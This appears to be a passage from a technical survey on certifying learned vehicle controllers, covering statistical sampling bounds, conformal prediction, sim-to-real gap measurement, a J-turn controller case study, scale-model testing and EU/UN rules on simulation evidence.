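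Akella and colleagues checked the theorem on three known distributions, with 5,000 samples per trial, and all 360 bounds held. *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (2023) applies the same bound to robots whose runs can end differently from the same start. The tester does not need to know how likely each outcome is, as long as the runs are random draws from the same distribution.

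A developer who tests 20 controllers with 299 runs each and submits the best one no longer has 95% confidence in that controller's bound. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 64%. To keep 95% confidence for whichever controller is chosen, the developer needs 597 runs for each. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) includes this correction and notes that the number of candidates has little effect on the number of runs. It also lets the tester use the second- or third-worst run as the threshold, so that a single extreme result does not determine the bound. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, using the second-worst run raises the requirement from 299 to 473 runs. The tester has to choose the rank before seeing the results.

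### Independent runs and an unchanged distribution

The proof uses the product $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose a tester makes 299 runs in 13 batches of 23, and every run in a batch uses the same randomly drawn road surface. If the surface alone determines whether the car stops in time, the tester has made only 13 independent draws, and the confidence for $\varepsilon = 1\%$ drops from 95% to 12%.

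The future runs must also come from the same distribution as the test runs, with the same controller. If the distribution on the road differs, but no event's probability changes by more than $\tau$, the share of runs that do worse is at most $\varepsilon + \tau$, which is 6% when $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\tau = 5\%$. Extra test runs reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\tau$. For a target of one in a million, $\tau$ would have to be below a millionth, and no realistic amount of traffic data could confirm that.

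### Conformal prediction and scenario optimisation

Two older methods, conformal prediction and scenario optimization, rest on the same reasoning. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows how to derive the standard bounds of each from the other.

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a safety margin. The engineer collects $n$ errors from runs that played no part in fitting the model, sorts them, and takes as margin the one with rank

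$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

A new error exceeds this margin with probability at most $\alpha$. Suppose a model predicts stopping distances, the engineer has 99 test stops, and $\alpha$ is 10%. The margin is then the 90th smallest error. The next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it lands above the 90th with probability 10%. The bound requires only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs from one distribution always meet this condition.

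The 10% is an average over all possible calibration sets. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the exact distribution of this rate for a single set. With 99 stops, about one calibration set in twenty produces a margin that more than 15% of future stops exceed. The worst-of-$N$ bound is the special case in which the margin is the largest error. After 299 runs, an average of 0.33% of future runs exceed that margin, but the bound that holds with 95% confidence is 1%. Because a certifier has only one calibration set, they should ask for the 95%-confidence bound rather than the average.

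Scenario optimisation applies when engineers use the runs to choose the design. They sample $N$ situations and find the best design that satisfies the constraints in all of them. If the problem is convex and the design has $d$ adjustable numbers, a new situation violates the constraints with an average probability of at most $d/(N+1)$. Calafiore explains that a new situation can violate them only if it would have helped determine the design had it been sampled, and at most $d$ of the $N+1$ situations can do that. If the engineers discard $r$ awkward situations, the bound becomes $(d+r)/(N+1)$. With 299 runs and none discarded, the bound is 0.33% for one adjustable number and 3.3% for ten. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula does not apply and a trained network needs fresh test runs.

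Kashani, Strong and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Data-driven Invariance for Constrained Control of Nonlinear Systems*, use scenario optimisation to learn invariant sets from recorded steps, without a vehicle model. They then switch between lane-keeping controllers by checking which controller's set contains the current state. In a test on a two-state linear system, they fitted 441 numbers to 5,000 samples, which gives an upper bound of 8.8% on the average violation. The learned set included no unsafe states among 10,000 new ones, so the bound can be very cautious.

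The bound is also weaker than an invariance guarantee. It limits the share of sampled states from which one step breaks the conditions, but a car takes many steps and may visit those states on every drive. Kashani and colleagues warn that the set can be wrong where samples are rare, which is usually where the dangerous states are.

### A calibrated filter for cruise control

Most of the remaining failures in a September 2026 study come from the difference between one step and a whole drive. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter for cruise-control policies that are not retrained after deployment. They measured a simple car model's one-step errors on 500 transitions and used the 90% quantile, equivalent to about 9 cm of gap, as the margin. Every 0.1 seconds, the filter searches for the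 command closest to the policy's proposal that keeps this margin under eight versions of the model with different masses, slopes and actuator strengths. If it finds none, the car brakes fully. An adaptive version updates the margin and drops poorly fitting models during the drive.

Twelve policies, 11 of them learned, were tested in 2,400 simulated runs of up to 50 seconds. The controlled car followed another car that braked or drove in stop-and-go traffic, and the tests included a heavier car, a slope and weaker actuators. A run counted as safe if the gap between the cars never fell below 3 m plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds.

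| Filter | Safe runs out of 2,400 | Collisions | Steps with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 904 | 0% |
| Barrier function, one model | 1,785 | 0 | 8.1% |
| Conformal, fixed margin | 2,133 | 0 | 6.5% |
| Conformal, adaptive | 2,262 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Hand-set margin, five times larger | 2,287 | 0 | 6.8% |
| Barrier function, eight models | 2,375 | 0 | 8.0% |

The adaptive filter still failed in 138 runs, always by following too closely. The barrier-function filter with all eight models failed in only 25 and also drove more smoothly. It slows the car progressively as the margin shrinks, while the conformal filter only checks that the next step is acceptable. The adaptive filter is faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per step compared with 3.1.

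Zhou and colleagues traced the large prediction errors to the car in front. Their model assumes that this car holds a constant speed, but in the tests it braked at 4 m/s², which changes its speed by 0.4 m/s in one step. The calibrated margin allowed for an error of 0.09. In a separate one-step test, 97% of errors stayed within the margin, more than the guaranteed 90%, but in one group of 120 full-length runs, none stayed within it throughout. When they later added the front car's actual accelerations to the model, the largest error fell to 0.0035. This correction would not cover a front car that brakes harder than the one in the test.

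The theorem behind the filter needs conditions that the experiments did not establish. It assumes that the deployment errors come from nearly the same distribution as the calibration errors, but Zhou and colleagues did not estimate the difference. It also requires a margin about 1.8 times larger than the default, and full braking must preserve the margin whenever the filter finds no command. In a smaller study with 90,000 steps, the adaptive filter had no valid command in 808 steps, and in 276 of these the gap was already too small. The filter therefore lacks recursive feasibility. The filter also read the exact state from the simulator, so the experiments did not test the effect of sensor errors.

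None of the 2,400 filtered runs had a collision, but they covered only 200 different situations because the 12 policies shared the same starts. By the zero-failure bound, at least one policy collides in less than 1.5% of such situations, with 95% confidence. The bound would be 0.12% if the runs had covered 2,400 independent situations.

### Sampled starts and every possible image

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine sampling with proof in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. Their controllers steer from camera images. No equation describes how a road looks from a given position, so they train a network to generate the image from the vehicle's state and ten more numbers that represent light, road texture and other variations.

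For each sampled starting state, the verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for $K$ steps, whatever values those ten numbers take. If it succeeds for $V$ of $N$ starts, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the share of all starts that are safe is at least

$$\frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The guarantee is thus probabilistic for the starts and worst-case for the images. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts. At 95% confidence, the second term is 3.0%, so even if no run fails, the bound certifies only 97% of starts. The sharper zero-failure bound would certify 99.85% from the same data.

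They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft and a lane-following car in simulators, and on a one-tenth-scale car in a model town. The controllers first learned to imitate a conventional controller. Training then used the verifier's bounds as a penalty, concentrated on starting states that were hard to verify, and gradually increased $K$. The certified probability was significantly higher than with three earlier methods, and driving performance was about the same.

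The guarantee holds only if, for every real image, some setting of the ten numbers makes the image generator produce an image within a fixed distance of it. Ma and colleagues say that in practice this depends on having enough training data and a rich enough generator. For the model town, they had 400 hand-labelled photographs. A certifier could look for counterexamples among photographs that were not used to train the generator. The images are only 8 by 16 grey pixels, so it is uncertain whether the method would work for an ordinary camera.

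### Searching for failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to find a rare failure. Falsification uses optimisation to search for one, varying the starting state and the inputs to make the margin as small as possible. A run with a negative margin is a counterexample.

Each trial can take a lot of time or computation, so in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) search for counterexamples on a substitute that is easier to run. They fit a neural network to a few recorded runs, convert it into a formula, and compute the input that gives the formula the smallest margin. Then they try this input on the original system. If the system passes, the counterexample came from an error in the substitute, and they add the new run to the data for the next round.

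The test system was a simulated magnet that a neural network holds at a commanded height. The search found violations of two requirements within four rounds in all ten repetitions. It found violations of a third requirement in six of the ten repetitions, with an average of 4.8 trials. In one case, the substitute predicted a margin of −2.13, and the system's actual margin was −2.01.

The counterexamples to the first two requirements change the commanded height so quickly that the magnet never settles. Whether this matters depends on how the magnet will be used, because falsification looks for the worst input regardless of its probability. A search that finds nothing also gives no failure rate, because its trials are not random draws from normal operation. The tester therefore cannot count them as $N$ in the worst-of-$N$ bound.

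### Making dangerous events common

Importance sampling also steers the tests towards danger, but it keeps track of the probabilities. The tester replaces the natural distribution $p$ with a distribution $q$ in which dangerous events are common, then corrects for the change by weighting each failure:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{failed runs } i} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

Suppose the braking car hits the obstacle only if the obstacle appears late and the brakes are weak. Each happens independently in one run out of 1,000, so the true failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes each happen in half of the runs. About a quarter of the runs then fail, and each failure has the weight

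$$\frac{0.001}{0.5} \times \frac{0.001}{0.5} = 0.000004 .$$

If 240 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimated failure probability is $240 \times 0.000004 / 1000 = 0.96$ in a million, with a relative standard error of about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need about 300 million runs for the same precision.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the tester knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary stops, for a reason nobody suspects. The true rate is then 11 in a million. Only about 250 of the 1,000 test runs are ordinary stops, so there is a 99.75% chance that this failure never appears and the tester still reports about one in a million. If it does appear, its weight is almost 4, and the estimate jumps to 0.4%. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single set of 1,000 runs would almost certainly be wrong by a factor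 of ten.

In real traffic, nobody can choose $q$ by hand. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to choose it. The surrounding cars drive normally except at selected moments, when they make a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. The network can learn nothing about crashes from most moments in traffic, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data. In a separate test, the same filtering removed 99.3% of time steps.

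On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs when the traffic was altered to make crashes more common, compared with 0.000016% in normal simulated traffic. Reweighting the runs to correct for the alteration made the two rates agree. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, a reduction of about 2,100 times. Since crashes were 20,000 times as common, the reduction might have been ten times larger, but unequal weights made the estimate noisier. The estimate is correct for the simulated traffic, which the researchers modelled on recorded driving.

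Later work from the same group moved from testing to training. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) described the rarity of dangerous events as a general obstacle to deep learning for vehicles. In 2026 the group reported training a driving algorithm with near misses as well as crashes. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and safety performance improved by 90% at the university's test track. This relative improvement does not bound the remaining failure rate. Henry Liu, who leads the work, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training that fixes one fault produces another.

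### Is a probability enough?

The strictest view is that a controller whose failure could kill someone needs a guarantee for every run, and that a probability of safety is no substitute. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) comes close to this view, calling limits on expected cost unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses. Goodall also objects that methods which sample from a model while driving scale poorly and lose meaningful guarantees when the required level of safety is high. A simple calculation supports this objection. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, each step may have a risk of one in 100,000, and confirming that by sampling takes about 300,000 simulated runs at every step.

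Yet Goodall's own method also gives a probability, so rejecting all probabilities would rule it out too. The method lets the learned controller act only if a backup controller could then return the vehicle to an invariant set with high probability, and it adds up the small risks from all the steps. It calculates these risks from a statistical model of the vehicle rather than by sampling.

The opposing view is that a proof about the wrong model is less useful than a measured bound. Kashani and colleagues similarly argue that a deterministic guarantee from data often requires information nobody has, such as a limit on how sharply the vehicle's behaviour can change between measurements. A probabilistic guarantee needs no such limit and is somewhat useful even with little data.

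This argument is strong for runs on the real vehicle but much weaker for runs in a simulator, because three million simulated runs all share the simulator's errors (the next section examines how large these errors are). Because 299 runs are practical on a test track but three million are not, sampling can establish very low failure rates only in simulation, where the model is as open to doubt as it is in a proof.

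A probability can also come from a proof rather than from sampling. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) uses a solver to check, for a vehicle model with random disturbances, that a neural Lyapunov function $V$ falls on average throughout the set $V < c$. From a start $x_0$ in this set, the vehicle stays inside and converges with probability at least $1 - V(x_0)/c$. If $V(x_0)$ is a tenth of $c$, this bound is 90%. The result is exact for the model, but it requires the disturbances to vanish at the target, which rules out steady gusts of wind.

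It is probably most useful to prove what follows from the disturbance bound and measure whether the bound holds. The earlier claim about the braking car holds only if actual braking falls short of the command by at most 1.6 m/s². Suppose the largest shortfall in 299 independent track tests is 1.4 m/s². Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of such runs exceed that figure, and the proof covers the rest. Completing 299 emergency stops without a failure would give the same percentage, but the brakes can be measured on an empty track, and the proof extends the result to dangerous starts, provided the brakes work the same way there. If the engineers use the measurement to retune the controller, they have to measure again, because a changed controller brings the car into different situations, as Zhou and colleagues note for their filter.

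## How far simulation results carry over to the vehicle

The braking car's certificate assumes brakes that deliver 8 m/s², and shows a margin of 15 m when the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 10 m more than it has to stop, and hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s even under full braking. The proof is mathematically correct, and three million simulated stops at 8 m/s² would all have ended safely.

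The simulation gap is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the vehicle does under the same inputs. Engineers cannot remove it, but they can measure it, add it to the model as a disturbance and prove the guarantee again for the new model.

### Measuring the gap and repeating the proof

The measurement starts with the vehicle in a known state $x$. The engineer applies a known input $u$ for one time step and records the state $x^+$ in which the vehicle ends up. The simulator $\hat f$ then starts from the same state with the same input. Over many states and inputs, the engineer looks for a number $\Lambda$ with

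$$\|x^+ - \hat f(x,u)\| \le \Lambda .$$

The model for the new proof is $x_{k+1} = \hat f(x_k,u_k) + d_k$, where $d_k$ can be any disturbance no larger than $\Lambda$.

A tenth of a second of full braking should slow the car from 20 to 19.2 m/s, but on the wet road the car slows only to 19.6 m/s. This error of 0.4 m/s recurs at every step with the same sign and doubles the stopping distance. If the engineer includes the braking shortfall of 4 m/s², the margin becomes $d - v^2/8$. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the margin is −10 m, so the new certificate excludes this state. The highest speed certified at 40 m falls from 25.3 to 17.9 m/s.

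To check the vehicle model, the vehicle and the simulator have to receive the same recorded inputs. With the controller in the loop, a small difference in state leads to different commands, and after a few seconds it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the vehicle model. The recordings also have to line up in time. At 20 m/s, a misalignment of 0.1 seconds appears as a 2 m difference in position. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how Volvo Cars compared its in-house simulator with test-track drives. The engineers chose a representative subset of scenarios and developed a way to synchronise the track runs before the comparison.

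### A measured bound for small robots

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, carried out the whole procedure on small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. They modelled both kinds as a point that moves forwards and turns. They sent each robot to random places, gave it random commands and compared its motion with the model's, over 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the four-legged one. For the wheeled robots, they used the largest of 600 differences as $\Lambda$. By the worst-of-$N$ bound, this value covers at least 99.5% of such steps with 95% confidence. For the four-legged robot, they made only 100 comparisons, so that coverage is 97%.

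They then adjusted the controllers in simulation, with random disturbances up to $\Lambda$, until they could say, again with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of simulated runs would reach the goal without a collision. They ran the controllers on the robots without further tuning, and all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded. These results are consistent with the simulation but do not confirm the 99% success rate, because on their own they are also compatible with failure rates of up to 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged robot.

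The bound applies to single steps, and a run could last 200 steps. If errors at different steps were independent, 63% of full-length runs with the wheeled robots could contain at least one error larger than $\Lambda$. One such error would not necessarily cause a collision, but it takes the run outside the model the researchers tested.

The choice of random disturbances is a more serious problem. Suppose the braking car's deceleration differs from the command by up to 1.6 m/s². If a simulator draws this error afresh at every 0.1-second step, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and the stopping distance typically changes by about 0.7 m. Brakes that are always 1.6 m/s² too weak add 6.25 m. The gap between simulation and vehicle is often systematic like this, because a worn brake or a wet road affects many consecutive steps in the same way. The proof therefore has to cover every sequence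 of disturbances up to the bound, as barrier functions and reachable sets can.

An alternative is to compare the margins of whole runs, which accounts for errors that build up during a run. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, search for the test condition with the smallest average margin in the simulator, and separately for the condition in which simulated and real margins differ most. Subtracting the largest difference from the smallest simulated margin gives a lower bound on the real average margin. In the wet-road example, the simulated margin is 15 m and the real one is −10 m, so the difference is 25 m and the bound is −10 m, which matches the real margin. However, individual runs can fall below the bound, because it applies to the average margin in each condition. The search also has to include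 real runs in the conditions where the simulator is most wrong, which may be too dangerous for a car near a collision.

### A gap that depends on the state

A single number $\Lambda$ has to cover the largest error anywhere. For the wheeled robots it was 0.198, in a norm that combines metres and radians, although the robots travel less than 7 mm in one step. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, a paper from March 2026, replace the number with a function of state and input. For each state variable $i$, they look for a function $\gamma_i$ with

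$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w[\hat f_i(x,u,w)] - f_i(x,u)\,\big| \le \gamma_i(x,u),$$

where $f$ is a simple mathematical model, $\hat f$ a detailed simulator and $w$ the simulator's random noise.

The method covers the state space with small balls and runs the simulator many times from the centre of each ball with every available input. An optimiser then finds the lowest function of a chosen form that lies above all the measured differences between the model and the simulator. Two allowances raise this function further. The first covers the states between the centres and requires a limit on how quickly the model, the simulator and the function can change from state to state. The second covers the error of estimating an average from a finite number of runs and requires a bound on the variance. In the experiments, both the limit and the bound come from data.

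Sangeerth and colleagues tested their controller on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the simulator Gazebo. A controller from the group's earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting state. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The stated guarantee is 95.95%, but it applies only to the average path, and they leave guarantees for individual paths to future work. For example, a car that stops 1 m short of an obstacle on average can still hit it in many runs if its stopping point varies by 2 m.

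A certifier would need to check the calculation carefully before relying on it. In this test, the function bounding the disturbance was almost constant, at about 11.2 cm in each direction per 0.01-second step, while the robot can move at most 1 cm in that time. No controller could counteract a worst-case disturbance of that size at every step. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one pair of state and input at a time, but the controller needs the bound to hold for all pairs at once.

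The method measures the gap between two computer models. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator, Gazebo, is close to reality and leave measurements on real hardware to later work. Until the gap between the simulator and the vehicle is measured, the result certifies a controller only for Gazebo. Once it is measured, the two gaps can be added. For example, if a model is within 3 cm of the simulator and the simulator is within 5 cm of the vehicle, the model is within 8 cm of the vehicle.

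### Moving a barrier function to a more complex model

Engineers often find a barrier function for a simple model but need a guarantee for a vehicle with more state variables. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, a paper from February 2026, adapt the function instead of designing a new one. Their method requires a measure $m(z,x) \ge 0$ of the mismatch between a state $z$ of the simple model and a state $x$ of the full one, and a rule that translates inputs between the models so that the mismatch shrinks over time. If $z^*(x)$ is the simple state closest to $x$ and $h$ the original barrier function, the transferred function is

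$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = h(z^*(x)) - \varphi\big(m(z^*(x),x)\big).$$

The term $\varphi$ is a safety margin that grows with the mismatch. It serves the same purpose as the $0.2v$ subtracted from the braking car's margin to allow for slow brakes.

The size of $\varphi$ follows from three rates. Suppose the mismatch shrinks at a rate of at least $c$, the barrier condition lets the margin $h$ shrink at a rate of $\gamma$, and differences in the dynamics can reduce $h$ by up to $\rho m$ per second. Then $\varphi(m) = km$ is large enough if

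$$k \ge \frac{\rho}{c-\gamma}, \qquad c > \gamma .$$

With $c = 5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 2$ per second, $k$ must be at least 0.5. No linear $\varphi$ works if the mismatch shrinks more slowly than the barrier condition allows the margin to shrink.

The experiment did not test this margin. Bousias and colleagues transferred a barrier function from a point that can accelerate in any direction to a simulated quadrotor, which avoided all the spherical obstacles around it. But the simple state consists of the quadrotor's own position and velocity, so the mismatch with the closest simple state is zero, and so is $\varphi$.

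The proof also has a gap. It assumes that every input of the simple model satisfies the barrier condition, but a barrier function guarantees only that some input does, and the full vehicle may be unable to produce that input. For example, a level quadrotor flying towards an obstacle at its own height cannot slow down until it tilts, because its rotors push straight up. The filter's inequality contains the thrust but not the torques that tilt the vehicle, and changing the thrust does not help in this state. A certifier would have to show separately that the filter always has a solution on the full vehicle. Even then, the result would only relate the simple model to the full model, and the difference between the full model and a physical quadrotor would still have to be measured.

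### A J-turn controller outside its training conditions

G-Maneuver, a learned controller, had a reported success rate of 90.11% in simulated J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round and drives on forwards. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) later tested it in 1,152 simulated trials under varied conditions and accepted 16.9% of them.

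G-Maneuver produces a schedule with a fixed command for each of five phases and conditions for switching between them, rather than calculating a new command at every time step. The two most important conditions are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading change at which it starts to straighten out. Training used dry asphalt and a single starting state. It penalised collisions, jerky motion and errors in the final heading, but a car could score well while still spinning or sliding at the end.

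The new test counts only the rotation that happens while the controller is active, which must be within 10 degrees of 180. During the last half-second, the car must also turn at no more than 20 degrees per second and slide at an angle of no more than 15 degrees. The trials ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and covered every combination of these values:

- four kinds of weather, with friction coefficients from 0.6 in rain to 0.9 on a dry road;
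- four waiting times, from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds, between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre;
- four switching speeds, from 6 to 18 m/s;
- three switching angles, from 75 to 105 degrees;
- day or night, and three lengths of recording after the manoeuvre, none of which should matter.

The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), but in 20 of these it had not settled by the end, which leaves 195. It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees, and too far in 271. Failed trials were rougher, with a mean peak rotation rate of 181 degrees per second, compared with 150 in accepted ones.

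The simulator's looser built-in score would have led to a dangerous choice of settings. It accepted any heading within 25 degrees of the target and included the time after the controller had finished. A switching speed of 18 m/s with an angle of 105 degrees scored highest, with 54.2% successes. None of the 96 trials with this combination passed the stricter test, which puts it among the worst. The car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way. The built-in score also rejected 73 good trials because of collision signals while the simulator was resetting the scene.

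Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the drop from 90.11% to the test conditions. This holds for their grid, but the grid also varies the controller, because the switching speed and angle are part of what G-Maneuver learned. Six of the twelve combinations of speed and angle never passed, while the best passed 54 of its 96 trials, so the overall pass rate depends on how many bad settings the testers included.

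No trial with a waiting time of 0.5 seconds passed, probably because the simulated car was still bouncing on its suspension after the software had dropped it onto the road. A real car seldom starts a manoeuvre that way. Without these trials, the best combination passed in 75% of cases, which is much closer to the original figure. Fog had the lowest success rate, 4.9%, but the cars in fog were already rolling when the manoeuvre began, so the study cannot separate the effect of fog from that of the rolling start. The success rate was slightly higher in rain, where the road had the least grip, than in dry weather.

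The choice of day or night and the length of the recording had almost no effect, as expected. This is a useful check on the set-up, but it also means the 1,152 trials cover only 192 meaningfully different settings, each tried six times.

The researchers also looked for a way to find the failures with fewer trials. Their search starts with the extreme values of each setting, halves the distance between passes and failures, tries some central values and then explores around every pass. With 631 trials, it found 181 of the 195 accepted ones. It missed two small groups of passes at 14 and 18 m/s because none of the trials it sampled there passed.

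### Two J-turns in a real car

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then recorded two J-turns by an instrumented Mini Cooper S in an open parking lot. They chose a reverse speed of about 6 m/s, at which the simulation had predicted the turn could succeed without approaching the car's limits. The paper does not state whether G-Maneuver was controlling the car.

| | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Accepted simulated runs (mean) |
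|---|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak rotation rate | 40°/s | 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

The heading changes in simulation and on the Mini agree well. The peak sideslip angles (between where the car points and where it travels) are also close, at 87.6 degrees for the Mini and about 85 in simulation, but this adds little evidence beyond the agreement in heading. The Mini had no sideslip sensor, so the researchers calculated sideslip from the heading by assuming that the direction of travel stayed nearly constant. Under this assumption, any car that spins through 180 degrees passes through a sideslip of 90 degrees.

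They also treat the rotation rate divided by speed as transferable. Their peak values give roughly 7 and 23 degrees per metre for the two real runs, compared with 16 in simulations of the original training conditions. The real runs differ from each other by more than either differs from the simulation, so two runs are too few to establish a match.

The simulated forces clearly do not match those on the real car. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, tyres can accelerate a car sideways at no more than about 8.8 m/s², but the accepted simulated runs had a mean peak of 17.0 m/s². Under the original training conditions, the simulated peak was about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The simulated car also rolled only about a tenth as much as the real one, although a larger sideways force should increase roll. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.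 The training reward included neither force nor roll, so it could not have revealed this.

Two runs are enough to refute a claim about the simulator. If it predicts a quarter of a degree of roll and a real car rolls by two degrees, its roll predictions are wrong in at least that case. The runs also show that this car can complete a J-turn at low speed. They are very little evidence of how often it would succeed, since two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. In simulation, no combination with a switching speed of 6 m/s passed in more than 44% of trials.

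The runs also don't support conclusions about higher speeds. The Mini reached 5.6 m/s, while the simulated cars reached 12.8 m/s under the original training conditions. On the same path, sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so the harder of the two real turns would require about 25 m/s² at 12.8 m/s, almost three times what the tyres can deliver. The car would slide onto a different path, which the low-speed data can't be used to predict. To test the map of failures, the researchers would also need real runs in conditions where the simulator predicts failure. They propose such runs as the next step, but a failed J-turn can end in a rollover.

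### What a scale model preserves

Many researchers avoid such risks by testing on scale-model cars, such as the 1:28 race car and the 1:10 and 1:5 cars in earlier sections. These cars have real tyres, motors and delays, which no simulator reproduces exactly. Whether the results apply to a large car depends on a few ratios.

For braking, the relevant ratio is the stopping distance divided by the length of the car. With the same grip, the stopping distance is proportional to $v^2$, so the ratio stays the same if

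$$\frac{v^2}{gL}$$

does, where $L$ is the car's length and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Engineers call this the Froude number. A one-tenth-scale model therefore has to drive at $1/\sqrt{10}$ of the full speed, or about a third, and not at a tenth. The table compares both choices for a car 4.5 m long with brakes of 8 m/s².

| | Full-size car | 1:10 model, matched speed | 1:10 model, a tenth of the speed |
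|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 m/s | 6.3 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Braking distance in car lengths | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| Time to stop | 2.5 s | 0.79 s | 0.25 s |
| Car lengths covered in a 0.2 s delay | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

At a tenth of the full-size car's speed, the model reproduces the effect of the delay, but its stopping distance is ten times too short for its size. At the matched speed, the braking is right, but everything happens about three times faster, so the same delay has about three times the effect. Matching both at that speed would require the model's sensors, computer and brakes to respond in 0.063 seconds instead of 0.2. A model that responded faster than that would not show a delay problem that the full-size car has.

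Steering adds further conditions. In the standard single-track model, which combines the two wheels of each axle into one, the response to steering depends on

$$\frac{C L}{m v^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{I}{m L^2},$$

where $m$ is the mass, $I$ the resistance to rotation and $C$ the sideways tyre force per unit of slip angle. At equal density, a 1,500 kg car becomes a 1.5 kg model. If a battery and a computer bring the model to 3 kg and the tyres stay the same, the first ratio halves and the model responds more sluggishly than it should. Extra weight at the ends of the car also changes the second ratio. A builder can correct both with different tyres and a better placement of the weight.

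The limit of grip is much harder to reproduce in a model car. A full-size tyre is filled with air, heats up, deforms under load and has to push water out of its way. A small solid tyre on a smooth floor loses grip at different slip angles, and often either more suddenly or more gradually. A controller that keeps a model car from skidding may therefore fail on a full-size car even if all the ratios above agree.

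A scale model is good at exposing software and timing faults, such as a solver that misses its deadline or a filter that reacts badly to noisy measurements. It cannot supply the disturbance bound for a full-size car. Slow models can also make safety trivially easy. The wheeled robots in the 2022 gap study moved at no more than 0.2 m/s. With the braking car's deceleration, they would stop within 2.5 mm, so they could hardly reach a state where a collision was unavoidable.

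### What EU and UN rules require of simulation evidence

Regulators accept simulation as evidence, but they require manufacturers to show that it is credible. The European Union approves automated driving systems under Regulation 2022/1426, which requires manufacturers to document that a system poses no unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios. The regulation also sets the criteria authorities use to assess validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains (the simulators, models and data that produce a virtual test). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on judging whether such a toolchain is credible. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) adds guidance on approval tests and on the conditions in which a system is meant to operate.

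In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted common requirements for automated driving in two forms, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. The global technical regulation is instead implemented by countries through their own laws.

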